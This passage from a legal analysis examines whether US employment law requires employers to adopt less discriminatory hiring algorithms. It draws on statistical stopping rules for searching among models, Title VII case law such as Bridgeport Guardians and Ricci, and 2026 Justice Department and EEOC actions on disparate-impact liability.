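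Even records set aside for testing can mislead if they cover only people the employer hired. Coston and colleagues examined the equivalent problem in lending, using 7,414 applications for personal loans from an Australian bank. The bank could observe defaults only for the 44.9% of applications it had funded. When the researchers simulated lending decisions and defaults for all the applicants, the gaps between applicants from poorer and richer regions looked smaller among borrowers alone than among the whole group. An employer that tests a hiring model only on its own staff could underestimate the gap in the same way.

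Black and colleagues note that a model might narrow the gap between white and Black applicants while widening the gap between white and Hispanic applicants, or between men and women. The Upstart monitor would not recommend an alternative that created a new disparity for another protected group. Each such condition leaves fewer acceptable models, and an employer with applicants of many backgrounds would have to check many conditions.

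### When an employer could stop looking

Critics of the duty say that it has no end, because one more model might always be better. Richard Pace, a consultant to lenders, complained in 2022 that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer one. They treat the search as a series of purchases. Each new model costs something to train, and the developer should stop when the expected reduction in the gap is no longer worth the price:

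Expected gain from one more model = chance that it beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

The developer doesn't know how likely the next model is to be less discriminatory than the best one so far, or by how much, but can put an upper limit on both. If 60 models have failed to beat an early one, the next is unlikely to. The improvement can't exceed the gap that remains. Multiplying the two limits gives a guaranteed upper limit on the expected improvement from training one more model, which the developer could show to a court.

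Suppose the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points and the measurements are exact. Under the paper's basic formula, after 61 models the developer can say with 95% confidence that one more would reduce the gap by no more than 1.1 points on average. After 1,001 models, the limit falls to 0.1 points. The guarantee is cautious because it allows that any better model might have no gap at all. Developers who can justify stronger assumptions about how gaps vary between models can stop sooner.

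Actual gains shrank much faster. Hays and colleagues repeatedly retrained three common types of model on public data about credit, employment and mortgages. For every pairing of model type and dataset, each new model added only hundredths of a percent after about 60 had been trained, and for several pairings the gains were tiny after fewer than ten. None of the data came from a hiring tool, but if hiring models behave similarly, plain retraining would take most developers little work.

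However, a developer who has exhausted one method may still gain from another. Black and colleagues cite a report that FairPlay, a company that tests lenders' models, found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some in 300. The stopping rule applies to a training procedure that the developer fixes in advance. Once it shows that more retraining is pointless, the developer can still change the target, the data or the features, and those choices often have no obvious list of options to try. So the rule addresses Pace's complaint about endless retraining better than it does the wider question of how much effort an employer owes.

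A regulator, by contrast, has to show that an alternative exists. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out a statistical test for this, which allows for limited data. To qualify as an alternative under the paper's definition, a model must predict at least as well for each group and be at least as fair as the existing model, with a strict improvement on at least one of these. A model that narrowed the gap by making worse predictions about women would not qualify, even if its overall accuracy stayed the same.

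### Whether Title VII already requires a search

Black and colleagues say their proposal would not change the law much, because some courts have already treated alternatives as part of the employer's defense. Their leading case is *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), about a tobacco company's seniority system. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an employer claiming business necessity must show there are "no acceptable alternative policies or practices" that would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts adopted this rule by 1974. When the Supreme Court added the third step in *Albemarle*, it cited *Lorillard* elsewhere in the opinion but did not say whether employers still had to show that no acceptable alternative existed.

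Two later decisions suggest that it did, at least in the Eighth Circuit. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company banned beards for its delivery drivers, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The court said the employer had to prove that it had a "compelling need" for the rule and that no effective alternative existed. The company lost because it could easily have made a medical exception. *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006) concerned a meat plant's strength test that screened out women. The court said the employer had to show that other measures "could not produce the same results", and rejected Dial's argument that the plaintiff had the burden regarding alternatives.

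These cases help the argument, but they don't establish a duty to search. The pizza company could see its alternative without investigation, since it only had to excuse the drivers with the skin condition. Dial had not shown that its test was needed to reduce injuries. Neither court penalized an employer for failing to discover an alternative it did not know about. The closest authority for such a duty is the Uniform Guidelines' nonbinding instruction to investigate alternatives.

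The text of the 1991 Act weighs against requiring employers to search, because clause (ii) requires the plaintiff to show an alternative. If an employer failed at the second step whenever it had not looked for alternatives, plaintiffs would often win without identifying one, and clause (ii) would matter much less. As Black and colleagues reply, the clause would still cover alternatives that an employer missed despite a reasonable search. But that doesn't explain why Congress would mention alternatives only in the clause about the plaintiff's burden if it also wanted employers to disprove them.

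Another weakness of *Lorillard* is that it is an appeals court decision. A statement in the congressional record, which Black and colleagues quote in a footnote, ties "business necessity" to the concepts in *Griggs* and the Supreme Court's other decisions before *Wards Cove*. Those decisions include *Furnco Construction Corp. v. Waters* (1978), which gives much less support to a duty to search. Furnco relined blast furnaces, and its superintendent hired bricklayers he knew or who came recommended, instead of taking applications at the gate. An appeals court thought the company should have used a method that let it consider more minority applicants. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that Title VII does not oblige an employer to adopt the hiring procedure that maximizes minority hiring, and that judges are generally worse than employers at redesigning business practices and shouldn't try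 unless Congress tells them to.

*Furnco* does not settle whether employers must search for alternatives, because the Court treated it as a disparate-treatment case. In clause (ii), Congress told judges to consider alternatives in disparate-impact cases. A duty to search reasonably is also much narrower than a duty to maximize minority hiring. Still, an employer would cite *Furnco* against any rule that made it liable for not redesigning a valid tool, and the wording of the 1991 Act would support the employer. A plaintiff who wants a court to require a search would do best to sue in the Eighth Circuit, which covers seven states from the Dakotas to Arkansas, because *Pizzaco* and *Dial* are binding precedent there.

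## The employer-side position: plaintiffs have almost never won by pointing to an alternative

Employers' lawyers can argue that, regardless of how a court reads *Lorillard* or the 1991 Act, plaintiffs who propose an alternative nearly always lose. The record mostly supports this, but there are exceptions, and the clearest one looks more like the situation in Question 7 than any of the losses do.

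### Three meanings of "no case law"

People who say there is "no case law" on rejecting a less discriminatory algorithm may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that no court has adopted the EEOC's sentence, that no court has decided a dispute about an algorithm at the third step, or that plaintiffs lose at the third step whatever practice they challenge.

The claim that no court has adopted the EEOC's sentence probably still holds in late 2026. The agency cited no decision in 2023, and a year later Black and colleagues wrote that no court had addressed the related question of a duty to search. *Select Issues* was on the EEOC's website for only 20 months, and Title VII suits are slow. Edna Kilgo, a truck driver whose case is discussed below, went to the EEOC in 1976, and an appeals court ruled on her case ten years later.

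The claim about algorithms probably holds too, though it is less certain. Burris (2022), in *A Title VII Dead End?*, a student note on software that monitors employees, found no case law on alternatives in that field. *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known lawsuit over hiring software, dates from 2023, and its early rulings were about whether the claims could go ahead. Reaching the third step usually takes a trial or something close to one. A single new decision would make the claim false, so anyone relying on it should check for one.

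Neither gap in the case law helps employers much, since a court that has never faced the EEOC's argument has not rejected it. A long record of plaintiffs losing at the third step would help them more, because it would suggest that judges are generally unreceptive to alternatives and that an applicant who offered a better algorithm would probably lose too.

### The survey of third-step cases

The evidence that plaintiffs almost never win this way comes mainly from King and Wang, lawyers at Littler. They say they found forty to fifty cases in which plaintiffs tried to prove a less discriminatory alternative and failed every time. They describe nine of these, decided between 1981 and 2022. The total is rough, and elsewhere in the article they write that "only a handful" of cases have reached the third step at all. Both figures can be right only if most of the forty to fifty courts dealt with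 alternatives in passing.

Decisions on alternatives have long been scarce. Ten years after *Albemarle*, Lamber (1985), in *Alternatives to Challenged Employee Selection Criteria*, found "surprisingly few decisions" that focused on what an alternative was supposed to prove. Some courts said it proved pretext, while others rejected the plaintiff's proposal as unworkable without deciding what an alternative would prove.

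King and Wang defend employers, but they do not welcome this result. They call the third step the "neglected stepchild" of Title VII litigation and think it was a mistake to make plaintiffs find the alternatives. They remark that people able to design a selection procedure would be human resources consultants, not plaintiffs. They propose that employers search for alternatives instead, with the help of AI.

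The count also leaves out cases that plaintiffs won at an earlier step with the help of an alternative. Lamber argues that an alternative can undermine the employer's justification by showing that the challenged practice is only loosely connected to the employer's purpose. Something like this happened in *Pizzaco*, the case about the ban on beards. An employer that faces an obviously better alternative may also settle. The cases that reach the third step therefore tend to involve a sound test and a weak alternative, so it is less surprising that plaintiffs have lost them.

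### Why the proposals failed

The table sorts eight of the cases by what went wrong. Some appear more than once because the plaintiffs made several proposals or one proposal had several faults.

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| No adequate evidence of a smaller gap | *Gillespie* (1985), *Clady* (1985), *Zamlen* (1990), *Lopez* (2016) |
| No adequate evidence of validity | *Contreras* (1981), *Gillespie*, *IBEW* (2006), *Lopez* |
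| Added cost | *Clady*, *Erdman* (2022) |
| Too little detail | *IBEW*, *Chicago Teachers Union* (2021) |

In the simplest case, *Gillespie v. Wisconsin*, minority applicants for state personnel jobs challenged a written test that required them to draft a job description, write a memorandum to another department and evaluate some statistics. They said the state could have used an essay exam with more questions and shorter answers, a multiple-choice exam or a commercial test. But they had no data on whether any of these would have been fairer or as good at identifying capable staff. The Seventh Circuit would not accept a "bare assertion" that alternatives were possible.

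The plaintiffs in *Lopez v. City of Lawrence*, Black and Hispanic police officers in Massachusetts who had been passed over for promotion to sergeant, offered somewhat more. The process combined a written exam with a rating for education and experience, and promoted people in order of score. The officers proposed adding an assessment center (a set of exercises that imitate the job), structured oral interviews or a performance review. The First Circuit found too little evidence that these additions would have made the process more valid while reducing its adverse impact. Black and colleagues take *Lopez* to mean that a plaintiff must show that a method would reduce adverse impact at the employer in question, not just that it generally tends to do so.

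*Zamlen v. City of Cleveland* shows that a fairer score may not change who gets hired. Women who had applied to be firefighters challenged an exam that included dragging a 100-pound bag 70 feet and lifting weights overhead. They wanted the city to score it differently, which might have moved women up the list. But the highest-scoring woman ranked 334th, and the city hired about 40 firefighters a year. The Sixth Circuit doubted that any rescoring would get a woman hired. A hiring model can have the same problem if it raises women's average scores but leaves most women below the cutoff.

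The women in *Zamlen* also proposed testing stamina and endurance, in which men and women are more alike. The court accepted that the exam had deficiencies and that testing these traits would have been more effective, but it said the deficiencies were not serious enough to make the exam unlawful. This result is worse for plaintiffs than *Gillespie*, because the women lost on a proposal that the court thought had merit.

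In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles*, Hispanic auditors proposed oral exams in place of written ones. Their expert said people with Spanish surnames tended to do better in interviews, and interviews could screen applicants adequately. The Ninth Circuit thought this was enough to show a smaller impact. But the auditors lost because they had not shown that interviews would satisfy the city's obligation to hire on merit.

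In *International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers v. Mississippi Power & Light*, the Fifth Circuit ruled for an employer that had its own data to support a test cutoff. Laid-off workers with enough seniority could take the jobs of more junior colleagues if they qualified for them. Two Black workers tried to become storekeepers but scored below the cutoff of 180 on an aptitude test. They said the company should have kept its earlier cutoff of 150. The company showed that people who scored at least 180 were significantly more likely to become proficient, and it estimated the savings. The workers' brief did not discuss alternatives. At oral argument, their lawyer suggested having applicants perform sample storekeeping tasks but conceded that the suggestion was not especially precise.

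The plaintiffs in *Chicago Teachers Union v. Board of Education* also lost because their alternatives lacked detail. The school board had based layoffs on how many students it expected each school to enroll, and Black teachers and staff challenged the process. They proposed transferring people to open positions, studying the racial impact before any layoffs, dropping the enrollment projections, or finding other money. The Seventh Circuit pointed out that they had not said what should replace enrollment, where the money would come from, or how a study would remove the need for layoffs at shrinking schools.

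*Clady v. County of Los Angeles* is probably the most discouraging case for plaintiffs. From 1973 to 1978, the county hired firefighters under a court-approved settlement that reserved at least 20% of places for Black recruits and 20% for Mexican American recruits. When the settlement ended, the county switched to new written and physical exams. Black and Hispanic applicants proposed returning to the old procedure, and the county's own fire chief testified that the people hired under it were "equally as competent". The Ninth Circuit still ruled for the county because there was evidence that the new procedure was more cost-efficient, which the court counted as a legitimate need. The applicants also proposed returning to grouping similar scores together, but they had no evidence that this alone would reduce the impact.

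Added cost and doubts about validity both counted against the plaintiff in *Erdman v. City of Madison*. The plaintiff proposed replacing the fire department's physical test with the Candidate Physical Abilities Test, which other departments use. The trial court accepted that the alternative might be less discriminatory, but the city would have had to study whether it was suitable for Madison. The existing test had a good record of predicting who would get through the academy, and parts of it were designed around local equipment and conditions. The department also already had a comparatively high share of women. The judge thought the alternative might let in more women who would fail at the academy after the city had paid to train them. The judge also repeated the warning from *Furnco* about judges redesigning business practices.

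In both *Clady* and *Erdman*, the employer had looked for alternatives itself. Los Angeles County had surveyed the exams of more than 100 counties and cities, a search the Ninth Circuit called "extensive". The judge in *Erdman* concluded that the fire department had met its obligation under the Uniform Guidelines to investigate other procedures. These rulings suggest that an employer that can document a search is in a stronger position, though they don't establish the duty to search that Black and colleagues want.

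### Three possible exceptions

Plaintiffs have ultimately prevailed by pointing to an alternative in at least one case, although King and Wang write that they could find none. In *Bridgeport Guardians, Inc. v. City of Bridgeport* (1991), the Second Circuit ruled for minority police officers in Connecticut even though the city had justified its test.

The case concerned a 1989 exam for promotion to sergeant. Of the 115 White candidates, 78 passed (68%), compared with 8 of 27 Black candidates (30%) and 13 of 28 Hispanic candidates (46%). The impact ratio was about 0.44 for Black candidates and 0.68 for Hispanic candidates. The city planned to promote 19 candidates in strict order of score. White candidates had the 19 highest scores, and a Black candidate came 20th.

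James Outtz, the psychologist who designed the exam, had advised the city not to use it this way, writing that it "cannot be justified as valid for the specific use of strict rank ordering". He recommended "banding", which treats scores as equal when the differences between them are too small to be statistically meaningful. The employer then chooses among the people in a band on other grounds, such as experience and reliability. The city's civil service commission first voted 2–0 for banding, with three members absent or not voting. A few days later the full commission reversed this by 3–2.

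The trial judge accepted that the exam served legitimate goals, so the officers could win only by showing an alternative. The judge found that banding would impose no significant burden on the city and would help offset the exam's impact. The Second Circuit affirmed, agreeing that the city could have used banding to reduce the racial effect "without disserving its legitimate interests", since small differences in score did not reflect real differences in qualifications. Promoting from within a band was as likely as strict ranking to produce suitable sergeants.

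The officers in *Bridgeport Guardians* could not have established a violation without proving that banding would work, so the alternative was part of their case for liability. An employer's lawyer might still try to set the case aside as one about remedies. King and Wang note that plaintiffs have had more success when they propose an alternative as a remedy for discrimination that a court has already found, and their example is another case about banding police scores.

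There are better reasons not to rely too heavily on the case. The evidence that banding would help was thin. The trial judge said only that it "may lead to the promotion of additional minorities", and a court as demanding as the one in *Zamlen* might have wanted to know how many. The Second Circuit also relied on signs of pretext. The city had appointed no Black or Hispanic examiners for the oral test, against Outtz's advice and its own policy. It had turned down video simulations that its personnel director described as "virtually race-neutral", although it had the money for them, and it had insisted on strict ranking when it knew that all 19 promotions would go to White officers. The court decided the case under *Wards Cove*, before Congress passed the 1991 Act, but if anything that makes the case more useful to plaintiffs, because *Wards Cove* was harder on them than the law that replaced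 it.

*Kilgo v. Bowman Transp., Inc.* (1983) is a weaker exception. Bowman Transportation, a trucking company, required its long-distance drivers to have a year's experience driving long distances. By the highest count, 18 of the 1,424 drivers it hired (1.3%) were women, compared with 2.2% of truck drivers nationally. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia rejected the company's claim that the rule was about safety. Bowman had hired about 60 men who did not meet the requirement, and it accepted drivers with up to three drunk-driving convictions if the latest was more than three years old.

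The company therefore lost at the second step. The judge added that it would have lost anyway, because it could have brought back the trainee program it had used until 1974. New drivers were most at risk of accidents in roughly their first 90 days, and an experienced driver could ride with them for that period. Bowman already paired new drivers with experienced ones for two weeks to two months, so the cost would be small. In *Kilgo v. Bowman Transp., Inc.* (1986), the Eleventh Circuit affirmed and rejected all of the company's objections. The plaintiffs' alternative was therefore accepted in court, but they would have won without it. The trial judge didn't estimate how many more women a trainee program would bring in, and might have examined the proposal more closely if the case had depended on it.

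In *Johnson v. City of Memphis*, a trial court accepted that less discriminatory alternatives to the city's police promotion process were available, but the Sixth Circuit reversed in 2014. According to a passage that Black and colleagues quote, the plaintiffs had "no data showing that simulations provide equally valid and less discriminatory evaluations" than other practical tests. The plaintiffs in *Gillespie* had failed for the same reason nearly thirty years earlier.

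That leaves one clear win, one finding that did not affect the result, and one win that the plaintiffs lost on appeal. King and Wang are wrong that plaintiffs have never prevailed, but "almost never" is accurate. They do not describe *Bridgeport Guardians*, so a fuller search may turn up other wins.

### Whether a developer's records would change the result

Most of these plaintiffs lost because they lacked evidence, and a developer who compares models produces a lot of it. The test results for the two sales-job models would give a rejected applicant the figures missing in *Gillespie* and *Johnson*. The rejected model is a finished program, so a court could not object, as one did in *Chicago Teachers Union*, that the proposal lacked detail. Switching to it may also cost little, because the developer has already built it.

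Burris thinks that third-step claims against machine-learning tools will usually fail. Courts want data, not just a request that the employer change its software, and an outsider can seldom say how to change a model whose workings nobody fully understands. But if the company had tried different tools and recorded the results, Burris writes, that might be enough to prove that an alternative had a smaller impact.

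King and Wang expect the inner workings of AI tools to be proprietary, and think that ordinary employees would not understand them even if they saw them. This is a good reason to doubt that a rejected applicant could design a better model. It is less persuasive when the developer has already built one, because plaintiffs can demand documents during a lawsuit and hire an expert to read them. The expert only needs to know whom the rejected model selects and how well it predicts, not why it works. The applicant would still face the practical obstacles that Black and colleagues describe, such as the cost of experts.

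An employer could also argue that an alternative model's accuracy on old records does not prove that it is valid for the job. But the employer will usually have used the same records to justify the model it chose. If they are good enough to show that the chosen model is job related, it is hard to see why they would be no evidence at all about the alternative.

*Mississippi Power & Light* suggests a stronger answer. A developer who picks the most accurate model will often have records showing that the runner-up was slightly worse, and the employer can express that difference in dollars, as the power company did with its cutoff scores. The records would then help the employer. How large a difference a court should tolerate is unsettled.

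The employer side can also point out that some plaintiffs had evidence and still lost. In *Clady*, the evidence included five years of experience with the alternative and favorable testimony from the fire chief. In *Erdman*, the judge accepted that the other test might be less discriminatory. Both courts gave considerable weight to the employer's costs and convenience. A judge who did the same could reject a better algorithm because the employer might need to validate it, connect it to its other systems and retrain its recruiters. Still, these costs should usually be smaller than those of replacing a physical exam, particularly if the employer has not yet put either algorithm into use.

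*Bridgeport Guardians* is a better guide than most of the losses to how Question 7 would work in court. The city's own expert had recommended an alternative, so the officers did not have to invent one. It used the same exam, cost little, and rested on the idea that differences too small to measure reliably should not decide who gets promoted. The monitor of Upstart's lending model relied on the same idea when it compared alternatives. The city knew about the alternative and voted it down, much as an employer might look at two models' results and choose the model with the larger gap.

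The comparison is closest when an employer's developer or consultant recommended the fairer model in writing, and weaker when the employer only had the figures on file. Outtz had also warned the city that ranking people by their scores was not valid, and few vendors are likely to say that about their own product.

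## The opposing position: choosing a model for its effect on groups is itself discrimination

An employer that adopts the less discriminatory of two similarly accurate models can be sued by applicants whom the other model would have passed. In the earlier example, Models A and B are equally accurate, but Model A passes all five suitable men, while Model B rejects one of them and passes more women. If the employer picks Model B because it passes more women, a man who would have done the job well is rejected for a reason connected with his sex.

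Title VII protects that man as much as it protects the women. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet any extra requirement when they sue. Since 1991, a plaintiff has also been able to establish a violation by showing that a protected trait was a motivating factor in an employment practice, even if the employer had other reasons too. Equal accuracy then hurts the employer, because the effect on men and women may be the only reason for choosing Model B. If Model B had predicted sales better, the employer could say it chose the model for that reason.

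### What happened in New Haven

The main authority for this view is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2009. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a testing company $100,000 to write the exams. The company's staff interviewed officers, rode along with them and surveyed them about their work, deliberately including extra minority firefighters so that the exams would not unintentionally favor white candidates. The written exam counted for 60% of the score and the oral exam for 40%.

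| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

The city charter required the fire department to fill each vacancy from the three highest scorers. With 15 positions open, 17 white candidates, two Hispanic candidates and no Black candidates were eligible for immediate promotion.

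Some firefighters threatened to sue if the city used the results, and others threatened to sue if it didn't. The city's civil service board split 2–2 on whether to certify the results, so nobody was promoted. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had paid a neighbor to read the study materials onto tape and studied 8 to 13 hours a day. He and 17 others, all but one of them white, sued the city for discarding the results of exams they had passed.

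### The "strong basis in evidence" test

The city won in the lower courts. The trial judge reasoned that wanting to avoid a racially lopsided result is not an intent to discriminate, and that the city had treated everyone alike by promoting no one. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed 5–4. The majority held that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, and that this was disparate treatment, even with a good motive, unless the city had a lawful justification.

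The city argued that using the test results might have made it liable for disparate impact. The firefighters wanted the Court to hold that avoiding such liability could never excuse a race-based decision, or at least that it could do so only if the employer was actually in violation. The Court thought the first rule ignored Congress's decision to ban disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination, and that the second would bring voluntary compliance "to a near standstill". The majority also rejected the city's proposal that a good-faith belief that the decision was needed to comply with the law should be enough, because employers would then throw out sound tests at the slightest hint of a gap, which would amount to a quota system.

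The Court took its standard from its constitutional cases on government programs to remedy past discrimination. An employer may intentionally discriminate to avoid a disparate impact only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" to believe that it will otherwise be liable. In *United States v. Brennan* (2011), which King and Wang quote, the Second Circuit described this standard as requiring more than speculation or fear of a lawsuit, but less than the proof a plaintiff would need to win.

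Even a gap in pass rates as large as New Haven's does not meet the standard on its own. The city would have been liable only if the exams were not job related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. It had good evidence that the exams were job related, and it never asked for the validity report provided for in its contract with the testing company.

The majority also applied the test in reverse. If Black firefighters sued after the city certified the results, the city could defend itself by showing a strong basis to believe that discarding the results would have been disparate treatment. An employer accused of refusing a less discriminatory algorithm would probably try the same defense, which would work only if the employer could show a strong basis to believe that adopting the algorithm would have been illegal.

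### How the Court treated the alternatives

New Haven proposed three alternatives, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected all of them. One would have weighted the oral exam at 70% and the written exam at 30%, bringing three Black candidates into consideration. The city had no evidence that this weighting would identify good officers equally well. The Court presumed that the existing 60/40 split was rational because the city had negotiated it with the firefighters' union. It added that changing the formula could well have violated Title VII's ban on altering test scores by race.

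The city also pointed to assessment centers, but its evidence was a few remarks by a consultant who had not studied the exams in detail and who competed with the company that wrote them. Other testimony indicated that the department could not have used an assessment center for that round of promotions.

The remaining proposal was banding, which in New Haven meant rounding scores to the nearest whole number and treating equal rounded scores as ties. It would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible. The Court held that banding was not legally available, because a city that banded scores after seeing the results, to make minority scores appear higher, would be adjusting scores by race.

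This makes *Bridgeport Guardians*, in which police officers won by proposing banding, a weaker precedent than it looks. The Second Circuit decided the case in 1991, before Congress banned altering scores later that year. A city in Bridgeport's position today would need to show that it banded scores because small differences were meaningless, as its own expert had advised, and not because of who would move up.

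The 30/70 proposal is the closest comparison to the choice between two algorithms. Both exams already existed and the change required only arithmetic, much like changing the weights in a model. The proposal failed mainly because New Haven lacked the evidence that a developer would have after testing two models on the same records.

### The statutory bans, and Chicago's two lists

The Court relied on the ban in 42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l), under which an employer may not adjust the scores of an employment-related test, use different cutoffs, or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer that added five points to every woman's score from a hiring model, or set a lower cutoff for women, would be doing what the provision prohibits. An employer that chose Model B would be scoring men and women by the same formula with the same cutoff. The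 provision covers that choice only if picking a formula for its effect on groups counts as altering results, which is hard to argue when the employer picks the formula before there are any results.

Opponents of the EEOC's position also cite § 2000e-2(j), which provides that nothing in Title VII requires an employer to give preferential treatment to any group because of an imbalance in its workforce. They can argue that a duty to adopt Model B is a duty to prefer women. However, clause (ii) of the disparate-impact provision, which Congress added 27 years after the rule on preferences, requires employers to give up some practices. The two provisions are consistent if replacing a practice for everyone is not a preference. King and Wang also note that § 2000e-2(j) limits what the law may require of employers and does not address what they do voluntarily.

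*Biondo v. City of Chicago* (2004) is an example of a preference. Chicago gave an exam for promotion to fire lieutenant in 1986, and 29% of those who took it were Black or Hispanic, according to Judge Easterbrook's opinion. The fire department feared a disparate-impact suit, so it kept separate promotion lists for white and minority firefighters to advance a representative number of minority candidates. White firefighters sued. The Seventh Circuit said that the 1991 Act "explicitly forbids the dual-list response to disparate impact".

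King and Wang describe the case as a ruling that the lists violated § 2000e-2(l). That can't be quite right, since the exam took place five years before Congress enacted the provision, and the docket number in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Biondo v. City of Chicago* dates the suit to 1988. The sentence is better read as the court's view of what current law prohibits. Because Chicago was a public employer, the Constitution also applied, and the court rejected the idea that complying with a federal statute automatically justifies a government's use of race.

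The court also said that § 2000e-2(l) also forbids differential validation, in which an employer accepts a lower score from one group because that score predicts the same chance of success on the job. A machine-learning model that receives each applicant's race and learns a different relationship between scores and performance for each group would do something very similar, so on this reading it would be unlawful even if it were more accurate.

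### Justice Scalia's argument about design

Chicago and New Haven both acted after seeing the scores. An employer that chooses Model B before launch can say that it did not. Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci* is the best answer to that defense. He asked whether a private employer would be guilty of discrimination if it avoided a racial quota but deliberately designed its hiring practices to achieve the same end. He answered "Surely he would" and wrote that the discrimination would still be occurring, "just one step up the chain".

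Scalia aimed this argument at Congress more than at employers. He wrote that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions put "a racial thumb on the scales" by pushing employers to make decisions based on racial outcomes. He reasoned that if the federal government may not discriminate by race, it should not be able to make employers do so. He thought the law might survive as an "evidentiary tool" for uncovering intentional discrimination, but doubted that it was one, because it gives no defense to an employer that acted in good faith. In his view, the majority had merely postponed "the evil day" when the Court would have to decide whether disparate-impact law is constitutional.

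No other justice joined the concurrence. It also helps employers for now, because Scalia agreed that Title VII as written "affirmatively requires" race-based action when an employer would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. An employer that chose Model B to avoid liability would therefore be obeying the statute, and the complaint against it would challenge the statute's constitutionality.

### The Justice Department's 2026 opinion

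Seventeen years later, Scalia's concurrence became the basis of federal policy. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, by then the EEOC's chair, asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC interpreted them. On June 9 the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

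The Office objects to the EEOC's reading. It accepts that Congress adopted disparate-impact liability under Title VII in 1991, and tries to save that liability by interpreting it more narrowly, so that employers are liable only for practices that reflect "a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". It models this interpretation on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act in a similar way. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* overstated the memo in reporting that the Office had declared such liability unconstitutional.

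The Uniform Guidelines fail under that interpretation. The Office objects that they make employers liable for unequal effects regardless of likely intent, and so push employers to balance their workforces by race. It also thinks the required validity studies are far too demanding, and counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study.

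The Office would presume that ordinary selection procedures, such as background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements, are justified as job related. Only practices with "no plausible job-relatedness" could create liability, and a practice would count as a business necessity even if it were only convenient or helpful. The opinion does not mention algorithms, but an employer could argue that a model trained to predict sales is at least as plausibly job related as an SAT score.

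This is the weakest part of the opinion. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court struck down a high-school diploma requirement and a standardized intelligence test. The Office acknowledges in its history of the statute that Congress changed the burden of proof in 1991. A presumption in the employer's favor would return much of that burden to the plaintiff.

Third, the Office says a plaintiff would have to prove that an available alternative has less disparate impact and serves the employer's goals "just as well", with cost and other burdens taken into account. If the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable", the Office says the employer's judgment should prevail. The Office treats this proof as a prerequisite to any disparate-impact liability, but under clause (i) of the statute, a plaintiff can win without proving an alternative when the employer fails to justify its practice.

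The reasoning behind this standard supports Question 7 more than the Office may have intended. The Office explains that refusing an alternative with no downside supports a strong inference that the employer wanted the disparate effect. An employer that has two models that are equally accurate and cost the same, and picks the one that passes fewer women, fits that description well. The EEOC's 2023 sentence therefore describes a possible violation even on the government's narrow reading.

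But the Office also writes that a race-neutral action is intentional discrimination when its purpose is to alter the racial balance. Together, these two positions leave the employer open to suspicion whichever model it picks. Under *Ricci*, a strong basis in evidence would justify choosing the model with the smaller gap, but the Office points out that the Court expressly declined to say whether that standard satisfies the Constitution.

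### The end of the affirmative-action guidelines

The Office also attacked the EEOC's 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action. These had allowed an employer whose analysis showed an "actual or potential adverse impact" to adopt practices that would eliminate that impact. An employer that switched to a less discriminatory model under a written plan could have argued that it was following the guidelines.

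On June 29, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind the guidelines and a related section of its compliance manual, saying that they conflicted with the text of Title VII and with later Supreme Court decisions (EEOC, 2026). The rescission took effect on July 6.

Employers also lost a defense when the EEOC rescinded the guidelines. Under section 713(b) of Title VII, an employer that relies in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretation can cite that reliance as a defense if sued. DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association, explains that this defense protected employers with a written, dated plan that conformed to the guidelines. The guidelines no longer provide that defense for actions taken after the rescission, though earlier actions keep whatever protection they had.

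Losing the guidelines may make little practical difference to employers. According to DirectEmployers, the commission could find no court decision in which the guidelines had protected an employer. The Supreme Court cases that allow some voluntary affirmative action also remain in place. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* cites *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), in which the Court upheld a temporary plan that reserved half the places in a training program for Black employees. The commission declined to say whether *Weber* is still good law, and the Office of Legal Counsel suggested that later decisions have undermined it. An employer with a better defense for choosing a model would be unwise to rely mainly on *Weber*.

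### What the opinion's critics say

On July 1, 2026, a group of former EEOC officials published a reply to the Justice Department, calling its opinion "legally flawed" and warning that it could mislead employers (summarized in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). The group included former chairs Jenny Yang and Charlotte Burrows, who had approved *Select Issues*.

Critics of the Office's opinion argue that Title VII has never been limited to bad motives, since it has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities since 1964. They say the presumption of job-relatedness contradicts the statute, and that *Callais* has little to do with hiring tests because it concerned the deliberate use of race in drawing congressional districts. They also object that the Office relied on Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci* and ignored how the majority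 had reconciled disparate treatment with disparate impact. They describe disparate-impact law as one of the few legal checks on automated hiring, and think the opinion would let employers use AI tools without validating them.

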